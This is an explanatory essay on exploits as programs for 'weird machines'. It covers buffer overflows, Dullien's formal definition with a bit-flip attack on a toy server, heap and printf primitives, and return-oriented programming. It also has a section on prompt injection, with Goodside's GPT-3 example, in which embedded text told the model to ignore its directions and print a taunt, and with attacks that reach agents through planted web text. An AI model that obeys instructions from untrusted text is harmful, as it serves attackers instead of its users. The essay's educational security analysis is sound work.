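# Exploits as programs for weird machines, and whether language models are unusually easy to program

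## What an exploit is, and why researchers call it a program

In computer security, an exploit is a sequence of inputs that uses a flaw in a system to break a rule the system should enforce. The input may be a file, a network message, or a name typed into a form. Since about 2009, some security researchers have described the more advanced exploits as programs. In their view, the attacker finds an unintended computer inside the target, which they call a weird machine, and programs it with crafted input. Researchers developed this idea for ordinary software such as browsers and servers. It also raises the question of whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are unusually easy to program, because people operate them by writing instructions in plain language and attackers can do the same.

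### A name that is too long

Princeton University's *Buffer Overrun Vulnerabilities and Assignment 6 (The ‘B’ Attack)*, a lecture for an introductory programming course, gives a harmless example. A short C program prompts for the user's name, reads the reply one letter at a time, prints a thank-you that includes the name, and then prints the number 42. It stores the name in a strip of memory with room for 12 characters, and the number 42 a few cells further along. The program prints 42 as expected when the user types "John Smith", but prints 6,911,092 instead when the user types "Christopher Moretti".

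Memory is a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and computers store letters as numbers too. The program never checks how many letters have arrived, so it keeps storing them after "Christopher" and the space fill the 12 cells. The next three letters, M, o and r, go into cells that nothing uses. The e goes into the cell where the program keeps the letter it has just read. (By the time the program prints the name, that cell holds the user's press of the Enter key, which is why the thank-you line comes out broken in two.) The last three letters, t, t and i, overwrite the 42. The code for t is 116 and the code for i is 105, and the machine reads a number that spans several cells with the smallest part first, so the new value is 116 + 116 × 256 + 105 × 65,536, which is 6,911,092.

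A program's state is everything in its memory plus its current place in its instructions. The programmer intended this program to reach only certain states, and the number was 42 in all of them. The long name moved the program into a state the programmer didn't intend. A flaw that lets an attacker do this is a vulnerability. Here the flaw is a missing length check. CS 161's *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a Berkeley textbook, explains that C leaves this check to the programmer. The result is usually called a buffer overflow.

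An exploit is input that someone chooses on purpose to violate a security property, meaning a statement about what the system must never let anyone do. Mr Moretti's name is not an exploit, since it broke no rule that anyone cared about. Popa and Wagner (2020), in *Buffer Overflows*, gave their students an airline record in which the passenger's name comes just before the seat class. A passenger called Alice Smith who types too many Hs at the end of her name turns COACH into HHACH. If she types the right letters instead, the field reads FIRST. In another version of the exercise, the neighbouring cell records whether the user has logged in.

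An overflow can also overwrite data beyond the neighbouring variables. When one part of a program calls another, the computer stores a return address, the location of the instruction to go back to afterwards. In many programs, an overlong input can overwrite this address. In a Princeton assignment, students exploit this in a grading program that prints a D for everyone except one named professor, who gets a B. They must submit a name long enough to replace the return address with the location of the instruction that awards the B. The grader already contains that instruction, so the students add no code, only some letters and an address.

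### Where the phrase came from

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, first used the expression "weird machines" in an invited talk in 2009, according to *What are Weird Machines?*, an online bibliography of the subject. In *What hacker research taught me*, a talk at a security conference, Bratus (2010) said that a complex system always contains "One intended machine, endless weird machines", and that an exploit is code for one of the weird machines. Attackers were already writing such code. Since the late 1990s they had been reusing pieces of their targets' own code, and they soon began chaining the pieces together. Bratus argued that defenders were therefore wrong to look for malicious code, because an attacker could carry out a malicious computation using only code that the owner trusted.

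That December, Bratus connected this to trust in his talk *Hacking & Computer Science* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker gathering in Germany. To trust a computer, he said, is to expect that only certain kinds of computation will happen in it. Hackers test that expectation by investigating what the system can really compute, which is often more than its designers thought.

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, took up the term "weird machine" at a conference in Florida in April 2011. In *Exploitation and state machines*, he credited Bratus with the term and described the ideas behind it as folklore that everyone who wrote sophisticated exploits knew in part but hardly anyone had written down. He suggested thinking of a program as a set of valid states, with each input moving it from one state to the next. When an attacker corrupts the memory,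 the number of possible states grows enormously, and the same moves now turn one invalid state into another. Most of these moves crash the program, but Dullien did not think this mattered much, because at any given moment most instructions would crash an ordinary processor too. He described exploitation as "setting up, instantiating, and programming the weird machine". The attacker brings the target into a favourable condition, triggers the flaw, and then sends inputs that serve as the weird machine's program.

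Later that year Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), in *Exploit Programming*, set out the history and complained that academic researchers regarded exploits as minor, ad hoc tricks that offered no general lessons. The articles that hackers admired first described which features and bugs of the target gave an attacker dependable effects. Each such effect is called a primitive and serves as an instruction. The articles then presented the attack, almost as an afterthought, as a program written in those instructions. Bratus and colleagues called a working exploit a constructive proof, which proves that something exists by producing it, because the exploit makes the target perform a computation that its owner believed was impossible. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the owner was right, since there may be a program that nobody has found yet.

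In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), Dullien noted that different authors meant slightly different things by "weird machine", and he gave a formal definition. It starts from the machine the developer meant to build and picks out the states of the real computer that match nothing in that machine. An exploit is then "just" a program that runs on the weird machine and breaks a security property.

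### Inputs as programs

An interpreter is software that reads instructions and carries them out, as a web browser does with the scripts in a page. Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of research that Bratus helped to found, treats any software that processes inputs as an interpreter and the inputs as its programs (LangSec, 2026). Checking whether an input is safe is therefore much the same as checking whether a program is safe, which is widely considered difficult.

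In the Princeton example, each letter typed works as an instruction, roughly "put this value in the next cell and move along one", and the Enter key means "stop". Still, calling "John Smith" a program is something of an exaggeration and explains nothing new. Dullien conceded as much in his 2017 paper. Developers call their code the program and the input the data. An attacker can swap the labels, because each side calls whatever it controls the program, and the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. The swap changes nothing while the software works properly, since every input leads to a state the developer allowed for. It starts to matter once an attacker can reach other states, as happens here from the thirteenth letter on, when the same instructions write to memory that was never meant for names.

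Even carefully written software can't always check whether an input is valid before acting on it, as Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues explained in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011). They treated the valid inputs to a piece of software as a language with a grammar, and the checking code as a device that recognises sentences of that language. If every message has the same fixed layout, the device needs only a small, fixed amount of memory. If messages can contain other messages nested inside them, it needs memory that grows with the depth of the nesting. If the inputs can express any computation at all, no general method can sort the valid from the invalid, because the checker would have to solve the halting problem, which means determining for every program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Sassaman and colleagues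 concluded that input formats should stay simple enough to check, and that a system which accepts more complex ones cannot in practice be secure.

In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus describes the same difficulty from the programmer's side. A bridge designer plans for a stated wind speed, but a programmer whose code reads input has to allow for any input.

The effect a piece of text can have therefore depends on what reads it. Bratus and colleagues illustrated this with the Good Times hoax, a warning from the days of text-only email that reading a certain message would bring disaster. People who knew about computers laughed, because plain text could not take over a mail program. A few years later, mail programs displayed web pages and ran active content, so "don't open email from strangers" became sensible advice.

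### Text that a language model obeys

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts how it continues. It produces one token (a word or fragment of a word), adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Its context window is the stretch of text it can take into account at one time, which holds the developer's directions, the user's question and any documents together. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its predictions, and a conversation doesn't change them. A model can still take on a new task from instructions or examples in the context window, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a developer can set up a translation service by writing one line of English asking for a translation and pasting the customer's text underneath.

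In September 2022 Riley Goodside published an example of how this goes wrong. He asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text from English into French, but the text was itself a direction to ignore what came before and give a taunt as the translation. GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then rewrote his directions to warn the model that the text might contain a trick and that it must translate the text regardless, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again. A day after Goodside's first examples, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described them as a form of security exploit and proposed the name "prompt injection". (The company Preamble had probably found the problem earlier but did not publicise it at first, according to Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*.) That same week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3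 to answer any post about remote work, and strangers soon got it to print nonsense, its own hidden directions and a threat against the president.

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" for its likeness to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting a user's name into the middle of it, and a "name" with the right punctuation ends the command early and begins a new one. Sending the command and the name separately reliably prevents this, because the database then treats the name only as a name. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had come to think it extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how such models work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the usual defences as attempts to impose a distinction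 between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

Willison (2024) objected to the common habit of confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking. A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving advice on a forbidden subject. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions from an untrusted source as if they came from its user or operator. Willison's definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. A chatbot's user carries out a jailbreak but may be the victim of a prompt injection. This difference matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email or a web browser that act over several steps. An attacker can reach an agent without prompting it directly, by leaving text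 in a web page or a message that the agent will read later.

In both the translation bot and the C program that printed 6,911,092, the developer had a boundary in mind that the machine did not enforce. In the bot, it was between the directions and the text, and in the C program, it was between the name and the number. But the long name corrupted the C program's memory and put it in a state that nobody had designed. Goodside's text got GPT-3 to follow an instruction in English without corrupting anything, and the developer of a translation bot relies on GPT-3 to follow such instructions. So it is unclear whether a language model is a weird machine in Dullien's sense or an ordinary machine following instructions from someone who wasn't meant to give them.

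Exploits also differ in how much effort they take to write. Dullien compared a vulnerability in ordinary software to the assembly language of a computer that nobody has ever programmed. The attacker has to discover what each instruction does, and the instructions are often very awkward to use. Goodside's attack took only one sentence, but it was a very small program that produced a taunt. Its success on one model in 2022 does not establish that larger attacks take as little effort or work as dependably. The question therefore has two parts: is a language model a weird machine, and is it easier to program than the weird machines that attackers find in ordinary software?

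## The formal definition, and one program built two ways

Most descriptions of weird machines are informal. A researcher usually finds parts of the target that can serve as memory, arithmetic, conditions and loops, then argues that an attacker could combine them. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) follows this method, describes its proofs as only sketches, and cites Dullien's 2017 paper as the more formal treatment. Dullien applied his definition to a small server that he programmed in two ways. An attacker who can change a single bit of memory can steal a secret from one version but gains almost nothing against the other.

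### The machine the developer meant to build

Dullien starts from the idea of a bug. Saying that a program has gone wrong requires some notion of what a correct version would have done. He calls the correct version the intended finite-state machine. A finite-state machine is a set of states with rules for how each input moves it from one state to the next. Real computers have finite memory, so a finite-state machine can describe any program that runs on one, though it may need an enormous number of states. Developers rarely write the intended machine down. It is what they wanted, so it has no bugs by definition, as Dullien explained in an earlier talk on the same material, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016).

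His example is a server that stores secrets. A user sends two numbers, a password and a secret, each 32 bits long (between 0 and about 4.3 billion). If the server holds no pair with that password, it stores the new pair. If it already holds one, it prints the stored secret and deletes the pair. In that case, the second number the user sends can be anything except zero. The server holds at most 5,000 pairs. It prints 0 as an error if either number is zero, or if a new pair arrives when it is full.

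Formally, Dullien writes the intended machine as a list of seven things, θ = (Q, i, F, Σ, Δ, δ, σ).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the secret-keeping server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q | the set of states | one state for each possible content of the store |
| i | the initial state | the empty store |
| F | the final states | none, because the server never finishes |
| Σ | the possible inputs | all pairs of 32-bit numbers |
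| Δ | the possible outputs | all 32-bit numbers |
| δ | the rule that gives the next state, from the current state and the input | add the pair, remove a pair, or change nothing |
| σ | the rule that gives the output, from the current state and the input | the requested secret, or 0 for an error |

Nobody could draw this machine in full. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 states in which the server holds exactly one pair.

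A program can malfunction without endangering anyone, so the developer also has to state which facts about the intended machine matter for security. For this server, the informal rule is that you must know or guess the password to get the secret. Dullien makes the rule exact with a game, an idea he borrowed from cryptography. The attacker first commits to a strategy, which may involve chance. The defender picks a password and a secret at random. The attacker sends the server some inputs, the defender stores the pair, and the attacker sends some more. The attacker wins if the secret appears anywhere in the server's output. The server is secure if, for every strategy,

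P(the secret appears) ≤ n / 2^32,

where n is the total number of inputs the attacker sends. Someone who simply guesses passwords has one chance in 2^32 with each guess, so the formula means that no strategy does better than guessing.

### Sane, transitory and weird states

The developer has only a general-purpose computer and must write a program that makes it imitate the intended machine. Dullien uses a toy computer with 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each. The first seven cells act as registers, the processor's scratch space. The program sits outside this memory, where the attacker can't alter it. Even this small memory has 2^2,097,152 possible states, and very few of them correspond to anything in the intended machine.

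Two mappings connect the two machines. The first, instantiation (γ), takes each intended state to the set of real states that can represent it. There are usually many of these. For example, if the server keeps its pairs in a row of 5,000 slots, a single pair can sit in any slot, and all 5,000 arrangements represent the same intended state. The second, abstraction (α), takes a real state back to the intended state it represents. It is a partial mapping because most real states represent no intended state.

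Dullien calls a real state sane if α maps it to an intended state. Even a correct program is in other states much of the time. Storing a pair takes several instructions, so after the server has written the password but not yet the secret, the memory matches no intended state. Dullien calls such a state transitory if the computer will complete the intended step whatever input arrives next, and will print nothing before then. Every state that is neither sane nor transitory is a weird state. The Princeton program was in a weird state after Mr Moretti's name had overwritten its 42.

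Programmers' mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but faulty hardware and damage to the stored copy of a program can also cause them. The cause doesn't matter to the definition, which depends only on whether the state has a counterpart in the intended machine.

### The machine that appears

A program normally can't detect that it has entered a weird state. It continues to run, and each new input sets off code that the developer wrote for sane states. This code usually turns one weird state into another. Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that arises when the program's normal operations act on weird states. It also has seven parts:

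(Q_weird, q_init, Q_sane ∪ Q_trans, Σ′, Δ′, δ′, σ′).

The weird machine's states are the weird states, and it starts in q_init, the first weird state the attacker enters. Its final states are the sane and transitory states, because the intended machine resumes once the computer reaches one. The last four parts are inputs, outputs and rules, as before, but they may differ from those the developer intended.

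This definition treats the attacker's input as a program, which Dullien justifies with a diagram. The diagram first shows the usual view, in which a program is a series of instructions that move the computer from state to state and occasionally take in data. Nobody outside can observe the states between one input and the next, so Dullien merges the instructions between them into one large step. Each step then combines one input with one block of code, so the diagram looks the same whether one calls the input or the code the program.

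Dullien lists four properties of weird machines. First, they take their instructions from input. Second, nobody knows their state space in advance, because it depends on the details of the program and on the first weird state. Third, their computational power is unknown. A more complex program seems to give the attacker a more powerful machine, but how the developer coded each operation matters just as much. Finally, their instruction set is emergent, meaning it results from the program without anyone having designed it.

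These terms give an exact meaning to the three stages of exploitation that Dullien described in 2011. Setup brings the software into a suitable sane state, instantiation moves it from there into q_init, and programming makes the weird machine break a security property. The inputs the attacker sends in the last stage are the exploit, and any one vulnerability probably has infinitely many exploits.

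### A secret stolen with one flipped bit

After the defender has stored the secret, Dullien's attacker may stop the server once, at any moment, flip one bit anywhere in memory except the registers, and let the server continue. Few real attackers have this much freedom, but Dullien chose a strong attacker because a program that withstands it will also withstand weaker ones. Bit-flip attacks are also possible in practice. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Dullien used Rowhammer, a hardware fault that flips bits in memory chips, to gain control of the core of an operating system.

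One version of the server stores its pairs in a linked list. Each entry takes up three neighbouring cells, which hold a password, a secret and a link, the number of the cell where the next entry begins. To look up a password, the server starts at the first entry and follows the links. A second list connects the free entries, and the server records where the first of these begins. A new pair goes into the first free entry. When a user withdraws a pair, the server sets the withdrawn entry's link to the start of the first free entry, then records the withdrawn entry as the new first free one.

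Suppose the attacker uses the passwords 21 to 25 with the secrets 31 to 35, and the defender's password and secret are P and S. The table shows how the memory changes during the attack, with cells numbered from the first one after the registers.

| Event | Cells 0–2 | Cells 3–5 | Cells 6–8 | Cells 9–11 | First free cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker stores three pairs | 21, 31, 3 | 22, 32, 6 | 23, 33, end | free | 9 |
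| Defender stores a pair | 21, 31, 3 | 22, 32, 6 | 23, 33, 9 | P, S, end | 12 |
| Attacker withdraws 23, then 22 | 21, 31, 9 | free | free | P, S, end | 3 |
| Attacker stores two new pairs | 21, 31, 9 | 24, 34, 6 | 25, 35, end | P, S, 3 | 12 |
| Attacker flips one bit | 21, 31, 9 | 24, 34, **7** | 25, 35, end | P, S, 3 | 12 |
| Attacker sends 35 as a password | 21, 31, 9 | 24, 34, broken link | 25, 35, end | **12**, S, 3 | 7 |

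The first four rows show ordinary use, and the server stays in a sane state. Cell 5 then holds 6, because the entry that starts at cell 3 links to the entry that starts at cell 6. In binary, 6 is 110, so flipping the last bit gives 111, which is 7. Xu (2022) names the same cell and bit in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides for a software security course.

The server now looks for the last entry one cell too far along, so it reads cell 7 as a password, cell 8 as a secret and cell 9 as a link. Cell 7 actually holds the attacker's own secret, 35, and cell 9 holds the defender's password. The attacker sends 35 as a password. The server finds a match at cell 7 and prints the useless contents of cell 8. It then frees the entry as usual, by writing the number of the first free cell, 12, into the entry's link, cell 9. The defender's password is now 12, so the attacker sends 12 and the server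 prints S.

The attacker sent nine inputs. The security property limits an attacker with nine inputs to about a one in 477 million chance of success, but this attack is almost certain to succeed. The exploit is two instructions long. The first, 35, replaces an unknown password with a known number, and the second, 12, reads out the secret. Both make the server run its ordinary code for withdrawing a pair. In conference slides on the structure of exploits, Bratus (2017) described the general pattern, in which an exploit violates one of the programmer's models of the system while strictly conforming to another. Here the list no longer has the shape the developer intended, but the server still follows links and frees entries exactly as the code specifies.

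The setup looks like pointless shuffling, but the attack depends on it. The server must reach the defender's entry before the damaged link, because everything after that link drops out of the list. When the defender first stores the pair, it comes last. By withdrawing two pairs and storing two new ones, the attacker moves the defender's entry up to second place. (This works if the server adds new entries at the end of its list. The code in Dullien's appendix adds them at the front and never removes withdrawn ones, so it doesn't match his own account of the attack.)

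### Why the flat array resists the same attacker

The other version of the server keeps its pairs in a flat array of 5,000 slots, each with one cell for a password and one for a secret. An empty slot has a zero in its password cell. To find a password, the server checks the slots one after another, and it puts each new pair in the first empty slot. This is slow, but no cell in the array contains the address of another cell, so a flipped bit can change only a password or a secret.

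Dullien's proof compares an attacker who can flip a bit with another, the imitator, who cannot. He argues that the imitator can always produce the same outputs by sending more inputs. He assumes that the server is secure as long as nobody corrupts its memory, so the imitator can do no better than guess. The attacker who can flip a bit can therefore do hardly any better than the imitator.

Suppose the attacker flips a bit in a stored password. If the attacker knew the old password, the imitator could withdraw the pair and store it again under the altered one. An attacker who didn't know the old password knows no more about the altered one, so the flip gains them nothing. The same reasoning covers a flip in a stored secret. A flip can also turn a password into zero, which makes the slot look empty, but the imitator can do the same by withdrawing the pair. All these flips lead from one sane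 state to another, though in a way the developer didn't intend.

Two kinds of flip lead to a weird state. One gives two entries the same password, which the intended machine forbids. The server finds only the first, and returns to a sane state once somebody withdraws it. The imitator's memory still holds the two entries under different passwords, but the imitator can get the same outputs by substituting a spare password that neither side ever sends. (A spare always exists, because an attack that used every password would need more than four billion inputs.) The other kind of flip turns a stored secret into zero. The server then prints 0 when someone asks for that secret, and the imitator can get a 0 at any time by sending an invalid request.

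The imitator sometimes has to put an altered pair back into a particular slot. Because the server always uses the first empty slot, the imitator may first have to fill as many as 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and withdraw them afterwards. That takes up to 9,998 inputs, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000.

In the 2016 talk he gave a shorter argument. He listed the states that a flip can produce and checked that none of them helps an attacker. This list includes flips in an empty slot, which the paper's list leaves out. If the flip makes the empty slot's password non-zero, anyone who sends that number receives a 0, and the slot is empty again. If it makes the secret non-zero, the server still treats the slot as empty and eventually overwrites it.

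The talk assumes that the server clears both cells of a slot when someone withdraws a pair. The code in the paper clears only the password and leaves the old secret behind. This does no harm in Dullien's game, because the defender never withdraws the secret. In real use the defender would, and the attacker could then flip one bit of the cleared password cell to give the leftover secret a new password that the attacker knew.

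The final step of the proof, as the 2017 preprint gives it, also claims slightly too much. Dullien supposes that an attacker with a bit flip wins with a probability greater than n/2^31, which is twice the permitted chance, and tries to derive a contradiction. The imitator wins with the same probability but needs up to n + 10,000 inputs. The preprint puts the imitator's probability above (n + 10,000)/2^31, but the extra inputs only copy what the bit flip did and don't make success more likely. To contradict the security assumption, n/2^31 must be at least (n + 10,000)/2^32, and this holds only if n is 10,000 or more. For shorter attacks the argument supports a looser bound:

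P(the secret appears) ≤ (n + 10,000) / 2^32.

For an attack with nine inputs, this is about one chance in 429,000, compared with one in 477 million under the original property. The difference comes from the imitator's dummy pairs, and no known attack takes advantage of it. The flat array is still far safer than the linked list, where an attack with nine inputs is almost certain to succeed.

### What the two servers teach

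Both programs imitate the same intended machine on the same computer and face the same attacker, so the difference in exploitability comes entirely from how the developer stored the data. Dullien suspects that the links between cells cause the difference, because it is hard to guarantee that a reference from one cell to another stays correct. He thinks a linked list in the same memory as the flipped bit might be enough for "anything can happen", if the attacker can make the program add and remove entries. This is his impression, and the two programs don't prove it in general.

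The attack also never changes the order in which the server executes its instructions. Attackers often do change this order, for instance by overwriting a return address, and an important family of defences, control-flow integrity, is designed to prevent that. The linked-list server has perfect control-flow integrity and still leaks the secret. According to Dullien, attackers often hijack control flow because it lets them program the processor instead of the weird machine, whose instructions are awkward and undocumented.

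Academic papers often demonstrate the power of an attack technique by proving it is Turing-complete, meaning it can in principle carry out any computation. Dullien considers this the wrong test, because what matters is whether the attacker can break a security property. A developer could build a server that runs any computation its users send without ever revealing a secret, while the linked-list exploit needs only two instructions. *Turing completeness, weird machines, Twitter, and muddled terminology* (2018), a blog post written after an argument on Twitter, repeated the complaint.

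*Antiproof* (2026), by researchers who build tools to find vulnerabilities, draws a related distinction. A proof of vulnerability is a test that demonstrates a violation in isolation, while a proof of exploitability demonstrates that an attacker can do something harmful to a deployed system, such as run code or get past a login. For example, a program may read one byte beyond the end of its data, and that bug may be hard to exploit on its own. Dullien's flat array is a clear case of this gap, because an attacker can certainly put it into a weird state but can do almost nothing from there.

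It is usually very hard to prove that a bug is harmless, because one has to rule out every program for a machine that nobody has fully explored. Many experts believed that attackers could not exploit certain bugs in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache, or random bit flips in hardware, until exploits proved them wrong. Dullien managed such a proof because his server is tiny and a bit flip can lead to only a few kinds of state.

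Unexploitability is also different from correctness. A provably correct program can never enter a weird state through software alone, but a hardware fault may still put it into one. In an unexploitable program, every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads back harmlessly to a sane one, so the result holds only for that attacker. Dullien's attacker cannot alter the registers, and without this restriction the flat array would be exploitable too. The attacker could store two pairs before the defender stores one, then request the secret in the second pair. While a register holds that secret's address, 9, a single bit flip would change it to 11, the address of the defender's secret, and the server would print the defender's secret instead.

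### What the definition leaves out

The definition depends on the intended machine, which often exists only in a developer's head. Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019) wanted a firmer starting point, so *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* defines exploits relative to the source program, which is the program as its author wrote it. A compiler translates the source program into the lower-level code that runs. Under their definition, an attack is an exploit if it makes the compiled program behave in a way that no surrounding code in the source language could bring about. Formally, V is the vulnerable program, V↓ is its compiled form, A is the attacker's code or input, and C[V] is V running together with surrounding source code C. Then A is an exploit if there is no C for which the behaviour of C[V] corresponds to that of A[V↓]. The weird machine is the collection of all behaviours that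 such exploits produce.

This covers SQL injection. In the source program, a query takes a user number and returns that user's record. An attacker can get the whole table from the compiled version, and no code in the source language could make the query return it.

Paykin and colleagues also found a gap in Dullien's definition. An attacker might move the real computer from one sane state to another when the intended machine has no such step. No weird state occurs, so there is no weird machine in Dullien's sense, even though the software has done something its developer did not intend. Some of the flips in the flat array are moves of this sort, and Dullien deals with them in his proof although they fall outside his definition. The gap matters for language models because a stranger's text can make them misbehave without corrupting anything.

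They also objected that his approach treats harmless oddities as exploits, such as a C program that reads two neighbouring 32-bit numbers as a single 64-bit number. The C standard doesn't define the result, but with a typical compiler it is predictable and does no damage. This criticism is less convincing, because Dullien reserves the word "exploit" for a program that breaks a security property. At most, the C program would have entered a weird state under his definition.

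Dullien's game also leaves out side channels, which are ways to learn something from a computer other than through its output. In an example from Paykin and colleagues, a program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong one. Each correct letter before that makes it run slightly longer, so an attacker with an accurate clock can find the letters one at a time. If the attacker knows the password is eight lower-case letters long, this takes at most 208 guesses, while trying every possibility could take about 209 billion. The program never leaves its intended states. The attack wouldn't work on Dullien's server, which compares the whole password in a single subtraction, but his game can't represent it either way. Paykin and colleagues can include it because they can count running time as part of a compiled program's behaviour.

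Neither definition covers bad design. If a developer deliberately stores everyone's passwords in readable form, the program does exactly what the developer intended, and Paykin and colleagues admit that their framework counts such a program as unexploitable. Dullien's server has a similar weakness, because anyone can fill all 5,000 places with dummy pairs and leave the defender unable to store anything. An attacker can also lock the defender out of the flat array by flipping a bit in the defender's password. Dullien's security property permits both attacks because it protects only the secrecy of what the server holds.

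## How exploit writers build an instruction set from the target's own parts

The two instructions in Dullien's linked-list exploit were already part of the server. The attacker only had to work out what the code for withdrawing a pair would do to a damaged list. Larger exploits begin in the same way, and Bratus and colleagues divide the work into three steps. First, the exploit writer finds structures in the target that let input affect its internal state. The writer then turns the effects of these structures into primitives that each do one thing reliably. Finally, the writer combines the primitives into a program, which is a series of crafted inputs.

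In 2011 Bratus and colleagues regarded distilling and combining primitives as a well-understood craft, but thought that identifying the structures in the target that provide them still needed research. Real software has too many weird states to map, so exploit writers study the primitives, which they can rely on to move the target from one weird state to another.

### Two ways to write four bytes

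A program often needs an unpredictable amount of memory, for example to hold a downloaded picture. It gets this memory from an allocator, library code that hands out blocks and takes them back when the program has finished with them. An allocator by Doug Lea kept its free blocks in a linked list. Each block had a short header, and the header of a free block held the addresses of the blocks before and after it in the list.

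These headers sat between the blocks, so a program that wrote past the end of one block overwrote the next header with whatever the attacker had sent. When the program later gave that block back, the allocator updated its list using the attacker's addresses, writing four attacker-chosen bytes to an attacker-chosen location. The x86 processors found in most PCs have an instruction, MOV, that puts a value in a given place, and Bratus and colleagues call the allocator's version a "weird MOV instruction". Dullien's server had something similar, since it overwrote the defender's password while freeing an entry.

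The weird MOV is clumsier than the real one. When the allocator removes a block from a doubly linked list, it has to change two links, so it also writes a second value that the attacker may not want. The exploit then has to tolerate or repair the damage. Exploit writers gave this primitive a mock assembly-language name, aa4bmo, short for "almost arbitrary 4 bytes mirrored overwrite".

The C function printf contains another such instruction. Programs use printf to print text from a template, which mixes ordinary words with directives. Most directives make printf fetch a value from the stack and print it in a certain form. The stack is the region of memory that holds return addresses and the working data of unfinished functions. One little-known directive instead takes an address from the stack and stores the number of characters printed so far at that address. If a programmer carelessly uses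 an attacker's text as the template, the attacker can include this directive and control the stored number by making the output longer or shorter.

The allocator flaw and the printing-function flaw give an attacker nearly the same primitive, so someone writing the rest of the exploit can largely ignore which one supplied it. Defenders can also take an instruction away. Hu, Shinde and colleagues noted in *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016) that Microsoft's compiler disabled the printing function's `%n` directive by default and that Linux had an optional check on it, which left attackers with much less to work with.

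Before using a primitive, the attacker may have to arrange the memory. An overflow from one block damages only what comes next, so the attacker needs a useful target there. In 2007 Alexander Sotirov showed how to choose a series of inputs that make the program request and return memory until the allocator places the vulnerable block just before the right target. He called the technique "heap feng shui" (the heap is the region from which an allocator takes its blocks). The apparently pointless shuffling at the start of Dullien's attack serves the same purpose.

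### Chains of borrowed code

Attackers learned to combine such effects gradually. In the classic stack overflow, which the hacker Aleph One described in a 1996 article, the overlong input contains the attacker's machine code and a new return address that points to it. Bratus and colleagues point out that the attack also relies on the target's own code, though readers tended to concentrate on the attacker's. The target's copying loop put the attacker's bytes into memory, and the return at the end of the function jumped to the injected code.

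The following year another researcher, Solar Designer, showed that an attacker could borrow whole functions. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, a large collection of functions, some of which start other programs. An attacker can run one of these without putting any code in the input, by laying out data on the stack in the way the function expects and replacing the return address with the function's location.

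This mattered because defenders were starting to prevent processors from running injected code. Under a rule known as W⊕X, a program can write to a piece of memory or execute it, but never both. Intel and AMD added support for the rule to their processors, and all the main desktop operating systems adopted it. In Windows NT in 1995, by contrast, a program could execute any memory it could read, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, a 2018 blog post by the security company Trail of Bits. The company argues that each restriction like W⊕X made weird machines more valuable to attackers. Borrowed library code, for instance, is already executable, so W⊕X doesn't stop it.

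Attackers next learned to chain the borrowed functions. When a function finishes, the processor takes the next return address from the stack and jumps to it. An attacker who controls the stack can put a list of addresses on it, along with the data for each function, so that each function starts the next when it finishes. *Return-Oriented Programming*, by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, traces the first such chain to McDonald in 1999, on Sun's SPARC processors, and the first on x86 to Tim Newsham in 2000. Less than half a year later, Gerardo Richarte announced a way to write "any program, or almost any program" in this style.

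In *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, Shacham (2007) disproved two beliefs that had led many defenders to think W⊕X was still worth having. They believed that an attacker with borrowed functions could only call one after another, with no branches, and that the library's maintainers could remove the most dangerous functions. Shacham's attack, which he named return-oriented programming, calls no functions. It combines fragments of two or three machine instructions, each ending in a return, into what he called gadgets, which are primitives for tasks such as loading a value, adding two numbers or choosing between two branches.

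Many of these fragments appear only when the processor starts reading partway through an instruction the compiler produced. x86 instructions vary in length and follow one another without gaps. Shacham compared them to English printed without spaces, in which a reader who starts at the wrong letter can find "dress" inside "address", or "head" where "the" meets "address". In one function of the library he studied, starting one byte late turns two consecutive instructions into four different ones, the last of which is a return. To find such fragments, Shacham's software looked for every byte that could mean "return", then worked backwards to check whether the preceding bytes formed valid instructions. It found thousands in a single version of the C library, and he needed only a small selection of them.

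Shacham conjectured that any large enough body of x86 code would supply similar gadgets. Roemer, Shacham and colleagues then tried SPARC, where every instruction has the same length and starts at a fixed boundary, so none can be hidden inside another. They still found enough fragments for arbitrary computation, which shows that hidden instructions help attackers but aren't required. By 2011 other researchers had extended the method to at least four more processor families. Some defenders proposed protections that relied on attackers using return instructions, and attackers responded with a variant that uses none.

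### Programming with data alone

All these chains make the target execute its code in an order its developers didn't intend, which control-flow integrity aims to prevent. Dullien's linked-list attack bypasses this defence on a toy server. Hu and colleagues studied how much an attacker could do in real software without disturbing the control flow.

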